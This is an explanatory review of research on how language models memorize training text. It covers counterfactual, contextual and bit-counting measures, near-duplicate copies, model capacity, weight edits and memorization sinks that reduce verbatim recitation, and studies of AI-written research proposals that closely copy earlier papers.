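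The baseline also has a problem similar to the one with Feldman and Zhang's shortcut, because the average v comes from the model that trained on the passage. If training made the suffix more probable after every prefix, v rises too and the ratio understates memorization. Tiwari and colleagues suspect this is why the ratio levelled off for the passages with the highest counterfactual scores.

### Unseen texts as stand-ins

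Researchers can test a model on texts that are comparable to a training text but that it never saw, instead of asking how it would have done on the training text without training on it. Lesci and colleagues did this with the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions of each model. They compared groups of training texts with 2,000 texts that the developers had kept out of training.

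The two sets may differ in difficulty. For example, developers often remove duplicates from the training texts but not from the others. Lesci and colleagues therefore used a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in performance on trained texts) − (change in performance on untrained texts)

Suppose a model's average loss on a group of texts is 5,000 bits just before it trains on them and 4,700 bits some time later. Over the same period, its loss on the untrained texts falls from 5,200 to 5,000 bits. The trained texts improved by 300 bits and the untrained ones by 200, so the estimated effect of training on the texts is 100 bits. Comparing only the final losses would have given 300 bits, because the two groups already differed by 200 bits before the training.

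This method showed that larger models memorized more and retained it for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing measurable. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups of texts no longer had a detectable effect. The texts used last in training had the strongest effects.

Unlike the scores of Zhang and colleagues, these estimates describe particular models. But they are averages over groups of texts, so they can't show whether a model memorized any one document. The evidence for their accuracy is a mathematical proof rather than a comparison with retrained models. The proof assumes that performance on both sets of texts would have changed by the same amount without training on either, which nobody can observe directly.

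Contextual memorization is a stricter measure that compares a model's performance on a text with the best it could have done without training on that text. To estimate this baseline for each training string, Ghosh and colleagues find an unseen string that is equally frequent in the language and use the model's lowest loss on it.

They checked this against actual retraining with three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The estimated losses were close to the true ones, and the errors shrank as the training sets grew from 16 to 1,024 strings. But they ran this check only in three artificial languages, where a string's frequency depends on the same grammar rules that make it easy or hard to predict. In ordinary text, most long passages occur only once, so matching by frequency alone would give them all the same baseline, whether they are soup recipes or lists of consecutive numbers.

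## Why can a memorization score mislead about what the model learned?

A counterfactual score compares models that trained on a text with models that did not, so it measures how much their performance depended on that text. People usually want to know something else, such as whether a model can recite the text, or whether it learned the wording or a general rule. A text can have a low score even though the model can recite it, or a high score when the model learned something general from it.

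### Copies left in the training data

Suppose a famous line from a speech appears on thousands of web pages. Removing one of those pages before training might lower the models' accuracy on the line only from 95 to 94 percent. That page's memorization score is then 0.01, although all of the models can recite the line.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found this effect in a small language model. Near-duplicates greatly reduced a text's score, yet the model could reproduce such texts exactly or almost exactly. They recommend also measuring how each training text affects the model's predictions of every other text. This would show many small influences on the line from the speech, but they may not add up to the effect of removing all the copies together. For example, removing any one of a thousand copies may change nothing, even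 though removing all of them could halve accuracy.

Removing every copy at once is a difficult solution because a model can also learn a passage from versions that differ from it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such versions contribute. They had a language model write 100-token passages, added a random selection of them to the training data along with altered copies of each, and continued training four existing models on this data. Then they tested how well an outsider could tell from a model's token probabilities which passages it had trained on, and worked out how many exact copies would have made the passages equally easy to detect. The table shows how much one altered copy was worth for GPT-Neo 1.3B, where 1 is the value of an exact copy.

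| Alteration | Worth of one altered copy |
| --- | --- |
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 10 percent of token pairs in reversed order | 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
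| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Wording mattered more than meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random was still worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements badly distort the passage's meaning. Paraphrases were also worth more when they shared more four-token sequences with the original. The models seem to have pieced together the passage's words rather than learned what it was about. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were small and not trained from scratch on this data, so larger models may rely more on meaning.

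Suppose a passage occurs once in its exact form and 20 times with a tenth of its tokens changed. If each altered version counts for 0.65 of an exact copy and their contributions add up, the 20 together are worth 13 exact copies. Removing the exact copy leaves the equivalent of 13 out of 14 copies, so the counterfactual score will probably be close to zero. A search for exact duplicates would miss the altered versions.

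Near-copies like these are common. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a training dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimate that each passage also has about 4,000 near-copies that differ from it by at most 14 edits. Some come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few other details.

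Near-copies also complicate the evidence that repetition increases extraction. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30 percent of the repeated passages in The Pile had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. A tenth of the passages had as many near-copies as exact ones. A study that counts only exact copies will therefore underestimate how often the model was trained on some passages.

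### Choices behind the score

Averaging over training runs can hide large differences between models. Suppose ten models train on a text. Three then predict every token correctly, and the other seven predict 20 percent, the same as models that never saw the text. The average accuracy is 44 percent, and subtracting the 20 percent that untrained-on-it models achieve gives a memorization score of 0.24. But three of the models improved by 0.80 and the rest didn't improve at all, and the score can't show which kind a particular model is.

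The score also depends on how researchers measure performance. Suppose training on a 50-token passage raises the probability of every token from 0.6 to 0.99. Each correct token was already the most probable one, so the share of correct predictions stays at 100 percent, and the score is zero by the measure Zhang and colleagues used. But the chance of producing the whole passage by sampling rises from about one in 120 billion to 60 percent. Tiwari and colleagues calculated counterfactual scores from the logarithm of the suffix's probability, which would rise by about 36 bits.

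Researchers must also decide what to remove. Tiwari and colleagues removed one combination of prefix and name, such as "I live in the" followed by "United States of America", but left the name everywhere else. Their score measures how strongly the model links that prefix to the name, so a model could have learned the name well and still score low.

Suppose a columnist tells the same anecdote in twenty columns. Removing one sentence or one column from the training data will change little, because the anecdote is still in the others. Removing everything she wrote will remove the anecdote, but also her favourite phrases and opinions, so the difference in performance will include the effect of general knowledge about how she writes.

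### When one text teaches a rule

Suppose only one training document explains an obscure card game, and it works through the scoring of one hand. Models trained on the document predict 90 percent of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 40 percent, so its memorization score is the difference, 0.50. The models trained on it may have stored the example or learned how to score the game. The score can't distinguish between the two, because models trained without the document would lack both kinds of knowledge. Testing the models on hands that aren't in the document would help to tell them apart.

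Ghosh and colleagues observed this kind of transfer in artificial languages. Training a model on a string greatly improved its predictions of that string and also improved its predictions of unseen strings with a similar grammatical structure. The benefit shrank as the structures became less similar, and training sometimes slightly worsened predictions of the most distant strings. A high score for the training string alone does not measure these effects on other strings.

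### Three measures of the same training run

Ghosh's team used artificial languages because their grammars specify exactly which patterns a model can learn. One grammar generates strings of 72 digits through a series of choices. For example, one symbol becomes 312 with a probability of 95 percent and 123 with 5 percent. Because every choice is this lopsided, some strings are very common and others are rare. A second language uses the same choices with even odds, so almost no string occurs twice. The team used ten languages and 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

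One study compared three ways of deciding when a model has memorized a string. Two of them need a comparison model trained on the same data without any copy of the string.

- **Fixed threshold:** the model's loss on the string falls below a set value, such as 0.2.
- **Counterfactual memorization:** the model's loss on the string is lower than the comparison model's loss at the same point in training.
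- **Contextual memorization:** the model's loss on the string is lower than the lowest loss that the comparison model reaches at any point in training.

An invented example shows how they differ. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

| Epoch | Loss of model trained on the string | Loss of comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
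| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual memorization begins at epoch 2, when the first model's loss falls below the comparison model's. The comparison model later reaches the loss the first model had at epoch 2 by learning the language from other strings. Contextual memorization does not begin until epoch 4, when the first model's loss falls below 0.50, the lowest loss the comparison model ever reaches. The first model's loss falls below the fixed threshold of 0.2 only at epoch 6.

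The two scores at a given epoch are:

counterfactual score = (comparison model's current loss − model's loss) / comparison model's current loss

contextual score = (comparison model's lowest loss − model's loss) / comparison model's lowest loss

At epoch 6, the counterfactual score is (0.65 − 0.15) / 0.65 = 0.77 and the contextual score is (0.50 − 0.15) / 0.50 = 0.70. The contextual measure is always at least as strict because it uses the comparison model's lowest loss, which can never be higher than its current loss. After epoch 4, the comparison model gets worse at predicting the string because it is memorizing other strings. This raises the counterfactual score even if the first model stops improving, but it doesn't raise the contextual score.

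Both scores are proportions, so they can mislead about how large an improvement is. A fall in loss from 0.10 to 0.05 scores 0.50, while a fall from 4 to 3 scores only 0.25, although the second fall is twenty times as large.

### Opposite answers

Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the lopsided language and tracked a common string, a less common one and a rare one. By the fixed threshold, the model memorized the common string at epoch 6, the less common one at epoch 10 and the rare one at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the reverse order. A common string shares more grammar rules with other strings, so the comparison model can predict it well without training on it, and the model that did train on it takes longer to outperform the comparison model.

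The order did not always reverse completely. In another language, two of the three strings met the counterfactual criterion at the same epoch, but the measures still gave different results. They also differed on lines from Shakespeare and on web text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

The three measures even give different results for which language a model memorizes more. At the epoch when Mistral 7B predicted unseen strings best, it had, by the fixed threshold, memorized none of the training strings in the language with even odds and nearly all of those in the language with lopsided odds. By the other two measures, it had memorized nearly all of the strings in the language with even odds and a smaller but sizable share of those in the other.

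Ghosh's team concludes that a model must memorize some of its training strings to learn a language as well as it can, much as Feldman argued for classifiers. The experiments support this for repeated training on small datasets. Most used no more than 1,024 strings and 50 epochs, whereas large models usually train on far more text with far less repetition.

More training data also moved the memorization measures in opposite directions. When the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings, the model became better at predicting unseen strings. According to the fixed threshold, memorization rose, because the larger sets repeated common strings more often and pushed more of them below the threshold. According to the other two measures, it fell, because the comparison model also learned the language better, so training on a particular string made less difference.

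Someone who asks whether more data increases memorization could therefore get either answer from the same models, depending on the measure. The fixed threshold is more useful for judging the risk that a private string will leak, because it reflects how easily the model can produce that string. The contextual measure is more useful for measuring how much the model's performance depends on having trained on the string.

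### What the contextual baseline includes

Even in an artificial language, the comparison model may be copying to some extent. The probabilities in the lopsided grammar imply that about 16 percent of all strings are identical, and that another 20 percent differ from this most common string in only one group of three digits. If experimenters remove the most common string, the comparison model still trains on many near-copies. It may then predict the missing string because it has learned the grammar or because it has pieced the string together from those near-copies, and the contextual measure counts both as learning.

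The same problem affects the team's check on ordinary text. They took 10,000 strings that the model Pythia 1B can recite. Retraining Pythia without each string would have cost too much, so they compared Pythia with OLMo 1B, which had trained on a different collection of text. OLMo predicted 52 percent of the strings with at least 90 percent accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia on 39 percent. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such strings are predictable from context and that Pythia probably had not memorized them.

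This is convincing for strings of repeated words, but many of the other strings came from software licences, books and code. The two collections could easily contain copies of the same licence, in which case both models may have memorized it. Using a model trained on different data helps only if that data contains neither the text nor near-copies of it.

Ghosh's team acknowledges that measuring contextual memorization takes a lot of computation, and that their shortcut may fail when equally frequent strings differ in difficulty. They also analyzed strings by frequency without separating it from other properties, such as syntactic complexity. They used one fixed loss threshold to represent many different measures of recitation, and their results need testing on a wider range of ordinary text.

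The team also tried to reduce memorization during training. After each epoch, they calculated what share of the test strings the model predicted worse than before, and left out the same share of training strings until the model began to forget those training strings. The main version left out the strings with the lowest loss, which takes little computation to measure. A variant chose strings by their contextual memorization instead. It kept predictions stable for both rare and common strings, but the team considers it less practical because it requires more computation. In the artificial languages, the main version still reduced contextual memorization, and the average loss on unseen strings was similar or lower. When the team trained models from scratch on ordinary text, the average loss was slightly higher in five of six collections.

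### Counting memorized bits

Morris and colleagues avoid retraining by measuring how much a model helps to compress a text. An ideal compression program that uses a model's predictions needs about −log₂ P(x) bits to store a text x, so better predictions make a smaller file. The team compares the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

memorized bits = −log₂ P_reference(x) − (−log₂ max[P_reference(x), P_model(x)])

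If storing a passage takes 200 bits with the reference and 150 with the model, the model has memorized 50 bits. If it takes 230 bits with the model, the program uses the reference's predictions instead, and the memorization score is zero.

Unlike an averaged counterfactual score, this formula gives a figure for one text in one finished model, but the figure depends heavily on the reference. Suppose again that a training document gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A reference that can't multiply has to guess each of the 31 digits, which takes about 103 bits. A model that works out the answer needs hardly any, so the formula counts about 103 bits as memorized even though the model calculated the answer. If the reference has memorized the answer, the formula can instead miss memorization in the model.

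Tiwari and colleagues also point out that the definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a text, which no program can calculate in general. Morris's team accepts this and uses the models' probabilities to approximate it. The approximation can miss text that a model produces only after the right prompt, such as most of the digits of pi that GPT-2 can produce.

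Morris's team also trained models on different amounts of web text, cut into passages of 64 tokens with duplicates removed. With very little training data, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With enough data, they completed training passages at almost exactly the same rate as unseen ones. The team therefore attributes all the remaining completions to generalization. The objection from Cooper's team applies here, because near-duplicates in the training data could help a model complete unseen passages too.

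A model can retain information about its training data even when its extraction rate is zero. Some models completed none of their training passages, but researchers could still use the models' loss to identify which passages had been in the training data, with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is random guessing.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues used experiments with random text to estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per sequence. As the team added sequences, the total that a model memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 35,700 complete sequences.

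Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since a better training procedure might fit more into the same weights.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't apply to every model and task, because capacity also varies with what a model has to store. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter from invented facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines that result with the 3.6-bit estimate into a range of 2 to 4. In a similar experiment with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter.

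A memorization score also depends on the scoring rule. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes tests on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. With the largest datasets, several adapters scored zero because every training sequence took at least 704 bits to store. Yet in one model, training had reduced the storage needed for unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits, as the adapter learned the general statistics of the random tokens. The rule correctly excludes this general learning, but it also excludes sequences that an adapter has only partly learned.

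Even if we knew a model's exact capacity, we would know little about whether it had memorized a particular text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny part of its data. But a 100,000-token novel stored at 3 bits per token would take only 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity.

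## Do recitation and reasoning use different parts of a model?

Memorization scores don't show how a model produces a text. To find out, researchers can remove or alter part of a model and test what it can still do. If the model stops reciting training texts but still solves logic puzzles, recitation depends on that part more than logical reasoning does.

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of units called neurons, which process the information at each token separately. Each neuron computes a single number for the current token, its activation a, and multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers v from the model's weights. The block's output is the sum:

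output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its contribution to everything the model does. Researchers can also switch off an attention head or change individual weights.

Removing enough parts of a model will stop recitation by damaging the model as a whole. Researchers therefore test its other abilities as well, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of parts at random. They should also test memorized texts that they did not use to choose the parts, because parts that matter for a few texts may not matter for others.

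### Recitation and ordinary language skills

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubted that anyone would find a separate mechanism for recitation. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, except that one copy's data included a set of new passages, repeated many times. The other copy shows roughly what the model would have been like without those passages.

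In a version with 160 million parameters, the team examined 2,000 tokens from passages that the first copy could recite. The second copy had never seen the passages but correctly predicted about a quarter of these tokens. When the team transplanted intermediate values from the first copy into the second, the second copy could produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the second copy used its own weights for the part under test. In a few early layers, only about 30 percent did, so those layers probably hold more of the memorized information.

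Huang and colleagues concluded that a model stores information about some tokens of a passage and fills in the rest with its general language skills. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also links recitation to particular tokens. Zhang, Shang and Li find these tokens by comparing a model with one that had less exposure to the passages. They warn that intervening on every token often harms predictions unrelated to recitation.

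If recitation relies on general skills, it should be hard to remove without damaging those skills. Huang and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-Neo model that had been trained with other researchers' methods to stop reciting certain passages. With two of the methods, the model still recited 22 percent of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56 percent when they shifted or reworded the prompts. Some of that increase may come from trying about a thousand prompts per passage instead of one. A third method, which removed neurons, was better at preventing recitation but often left the model repeating itself.

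### Ranking weights by curvature

A year later, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed most recitation from a much larger model and left many other abilities nearly intact (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). Their method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights.

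For any one memorized text, some directions have very high curvature because a small change along them ruins the recitation. But these directions differ from text to text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 2 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 2 for the first direction and 0.1 for the second. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore harm recitation more than it harms widely used skills.

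Measuring curvature exactly would take far too much computation, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W, record the inputs and the gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes in the matrix's output.
2. Find the main directions in which the inputs vary, vⱼ, and the corresponding directions for the gradients, uᵢ. Each has a number for its size, μⱼ for the inputs and λᵢ for the gradients.
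3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

   W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

4. Rank the components by their estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ. Keep the highest until they account for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

A component thus ranks high if inputs often vary in its direction and the loss is sensitive to what it produces.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three weight matrices in the neuron blocks of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They used one set of memorized passages to choose the layers and another to test the result. The model correctly recited 99.9 percent of the test passages, each with a 48-token suffix, before the edit and 3.4 percent after it. On famous quotations, which were not used to choose the layers, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. An earlier method that learned from examples which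 weights to delete reduced recitation of the training passages nearly as much, to 6.0 percent, but the model still completed 60 percent of the quotations.

The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

An experiment with an image classifier shows more clearly what such an edit can remove. The team trained the classifier with random labels on a tenth of the pictures, and it could learn these labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, it reproduced 3.5 percent of the random labels, down from 81.6 percent, and labeled 66.5 percent of these pictures correctly, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The classifier had evidently learned enough from other pictures to recognize many of the mislabeled ones, but the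 memorized labels had overridden that knowledge.

### Where facts and arithmetic fall

Language models also have abilities that are neither pure recitation nor pure reasoning. The table shows how much of its original score OLMo 2 7B kept on several kinds of task after the edit.

| Task | Share of original score |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
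| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Two of these rows use questions from the same quiz, TriviaQA. The model's accuracy fell from 78 to 65 percent when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76 to 72 percent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore mainly harmed the model's recall of facts rather than its ability to understand the questions.

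After the edit, accuracy changed little on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives. The edited model could also still continue some very common memorized text, such as the preamble to the US Constitution. These results suggest that the ranking separates widely used from rarely used information, a distinction that only partly overlaps with the one between reasoning and recitation.

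The damage to arithmetic was often very specific. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model worked out all three numbers with the same steps as the original, then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its score on computer science questions from the same test stayed at about 26 percent.

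The "logical reasoning" row leaves out some exceptions. Accuracy fell from 62.4 to 39.6 percent on an object-counting task and from 70.8 to 62.4 percent on a task about following directions. Both tasks require keeping an exact count, so they may be closer to arithmetic than to the logic puzzles. On true-or-false expressions, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the edit may damage arithmetic because the model has memorized many sums, or because it calculates them with precise machinery that it uses for little else. Their simplest test, adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, can't tell these explanations apart, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of such numbers and a model could have seen the sum of every pair in training. Longer random numbers would make a better test. Until someone settles the question, the edit's damage to both arithmetic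 and recitation is weak evidence that models do arithmetic by reciting.

### Memorization sinks

Another approach is to train a model so that memorized text collects in neurons that developers can later delete. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first showed why this might be necessary. They trained models on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings to the repeated stories. Methods that look for the memorizing neurons after training could remove the random strings with fairly little damage to the model, but removing the natural stories did more harm. This supports the view of Huang and colleagues, since a model can use its general skills to store a story but not a random string.

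Ghosal and colleagues tried the obvious solution, which is to let repeated texts change only one group of neurons and all other texts change only the rest. The resulting model was worse at predicting new stories because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons that had learned the repeated stories made its predictions even worse, because the two groups had been active together throughout training and the remaining neurons had come to depend on the deleted ones.

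Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the main experiment, 70 percent of the neurons in each block were active for every text, and the other 30 percent were sinks. Each training text had an identification number that determined which sinks, about 30 percent of them, were active whenever that text appeared. After training, the team deleted all the sinks.

The method works because different texts reinforce the same general patterns, while information about one text tends to fade as the model trains on others. Every text can overwrite what the shared neurons store about a particular story. A sink is active for fewer texts, so the information lasts longer there. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such overwriting in ordinary Pythia models. Training on other data tended to worsen predictions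 of memorized passages that occurred more than five times, but not of rarer ones.

With the sinks deleted, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model. Its loss on the repeated stories was about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, compared with almost zero for the ordinary model. In larger tests, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 2 billion tokens of mixed web text and stories, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

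Even without the sinks, the shared neurons held a good deal of information about the repeated stories. The method also requires developers to identify repeated texts before training. It tolerated errors in 10 percent of the identification numbers but worked much less well with errors in half of them. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could still extract the stories. They designed the separation into their models, so its success there does not suggest that ordinarily trained models have the same separation.

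### Removing a few weights or most of the heads

Eichin and colleagues came closer to finding a separate mechanism in an ordinary model. They estimated how much each weight in Pythia 1B had helped the model learn 64 memorized passages. When they set the 1 in 50,000 weights with the highest estimates to zero, the model could no longer recite any of the passages, and its loss on other passages changed by less than 0.1.

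This seems to contradict the finding that recitation is hard to remove on its own, but Eichin and colleagues tested the cut on the same 64 passages they had used to choose the weights, so we can't tell whether these weights matter for other memorized text. They also did not test the edited model's reasoning. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, switching off a single attention head in the first layer had a similar effect, leaving only 6 of the 64 passages extractable. Switching off the head also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about a fifth. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

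In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for attention heads that GPT-2 XL could do without when predicting Wikipedia text, and switched off 729 of its 1,200 heads. They did not use memorized passages to choose the heads. The number of training passages the model recited fell from 5,540 to 473, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. When they instead chose heads with a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed a different set of 558 heads, and recitation fell to 1,133 passages.

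Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation even further, to 330 passages, but raised the perplexity to 147. So choosing the heads carefully only protected the ability that the researchers had used to choose them, and was no better than random removal at stopping recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that recitation is spread across many heads, but we would expect the same results if recitation were simply easy to disrupt.

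### Fragile tasks and separate stores

Exact recitation requires every token to be right, so small error rates compound over a long suffix. If a cut makes a model miss one token in twenty at random, it will still get 95 percent of one-token answers right but complete only about 9 percent of 48-token suffixes. By the same calculation, an error rate of 7 percent per token would reduce recitation to the 3.4 percent that Merullo and colleagues found. For the famous quotations, which required only eight tokens, the error rate would have to be about 20 percent. Errors in real text are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they show that exact recitation can collapse even when the damage to each prediction is modest.

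For example, when given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel up to the house number, the edited model continued with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say". "London" is not in the original, so this counts as a failure, even though the model produced the address and most of the sentence.

Merullo and colleagues also used a looser criterion, under which a suffix passed if about three quarters of it matched. Only 8.8 percent of the training passages met it. A few harmless slips therefore probably don't explain most of the failures, although one early mistake can make the rest of a passage diverge.

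One way to rule out fragility as the explanation is to find a second cut that harms reasoning but leaves recall intact. Researchers call the two results together a double dissociation. If recall failed after the first cut only because it is more fragile than reasoning, the second cut should harm it too.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation between reasoning and the recall of facts. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling one part of the model lowered recall by 15 percent and reasoning by 2 percent, while disabling another lowered recall by 3 percent and reasoning by 14 percent. They used only 30 prompts of each kind, so each of the larger effects amounts to four or five answers. Some of the reasoning prompts may also have tested recall. One example, which a model could answer from memory, says that Paris is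 the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

Even a convincing double dissociation would not prove that a model has two separate stores. Suppose a model uses the same weights to recite the sentence about Privet Drive and to answer a question about where the Dursleys live. Recitation might also need an attention head that tracks the position in the text, and answering might need one that interprets the question. Switching off either head would harm one task and spare the other, even though both use the same stored address.

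When removing part of a model has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because other parts may do the same job. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) zeroed a neuron that contributes to reciting the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model still produced the same continuation. Changing the neuron's list of numbers v did alter the continuation. With up to five such changes per passage, they suppressed about three quarters of 634 passages that OLMo 7B could recite. Each of the remaining passages still appeared at least once in 21 attempts. The researchers do not claim that their edits removed the underlying information, even for the passages that never appeared.

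## How can copying be recognized when the words differ?

A chatbot can present someone else's idea in entirely new words. Neither a search for matching text nor an extraction test, which checks for particular wording, will reveal this. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call one version of this "AI-mediated cryptomnesia" in *The Provenance Problem*. In their example, a chatbot drafts a paragraph whose argument closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by a scholar named Smith. The user has never read Smith, so unlike the people in experiments on unconscious plagiarism, he has no memory of the source to recover.

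Smith's argument could have reached the paragraph through a document the user pasted in, a search by the chatbot, or the model's training data. Earp and colleagues also point out that the model might have produced the same argument even if Smith had never written her paper. To establish copying, someone must therefore find the earlier work and show that the output depended on it.

### Experts told to look for sources

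Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents for the study, and the other 14 were examples that two earlier research teams had published to show what their systems could do.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three papers, and a 1 meant that it was completely original. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the supposed source papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. These authors confirmed the scores of 12 documents, or 24 percent. The figure rises to 36 percent if claims whose source authors could not be reached are included. The experts considered only two documents completely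 original.

One AI-written proposal for estimating how certain a language model is of its answers matched a 2023 paper step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The proposal came from a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, whose expert reviewers did not notice the source. The reviewers judged proposals on qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and on average rated the AI-written ones as more novel than the human-written ones.

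The instruction to assume plagiarism probably made Gupta and Pruthi's experts search harder, which helps find real sources. It may also have made them more willing to call a loose resemblance copying. Judging from the published scores, source authors checked 18 of the experts' claims and lowered the scores of 6 to below 4. The experts therefore overstated about a third of the checked claims, and the true share may be higher, since authors may be inclined to recognize their own work in someone else's. If the unconfirmed claims held up at the same rate, about 32 percent of the documents would count as plagiarized.

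The experts did not examine any human-written proposals, so we can't tell whether the AI-written documents were less original than human ones. Most research builds on earlier methods, and experts with the same instructions might have found close sources for many human proposals too.

Asking experts to rate novelty can mislead. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) asked six experts to rate the novelty of five research plans, each from a different AI system. Two plans averaged 4.17 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers suggest that more elaborate systems plagiarize less, but nobody searched for sources the plans might have copied, and each system's score depends on a single plan.

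### Why automatic detectors missed the sources

The system that wrote the 36 new proposals already included a plagiarism check. It searched a database of scientific papers and had Claude compare each proposal with the ten most relevant results. This check removed only about 1 percent of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks on more cases by having GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as research proposals that disguised the copying. The table shows how often two models recognized the plagiarism.

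| What the model had to do | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the proposal with its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Search for papers, then compare | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Identify the source without searching | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognized the match when they were given the source, so the main difficulty was finding it. GPT-4o's advantage in the last row may come from having written the disguised versions itself. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a search system for scientific papers, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. All the proposals in these tests were plagiarized, so the results don't show how often the tools would wrongly flag an original one.

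### What a similar idea can show

Even a point-by-point match doesn't show where a method came from. Before Claude wrote the 36 proposals, the system retrieved related papers and gave them to Claude as material. A copied method could therefore have come from the prompt rather than the model's weights. Using it without crediting the paper would still be plagiarism, but it wouldn't be evidence of memorization.

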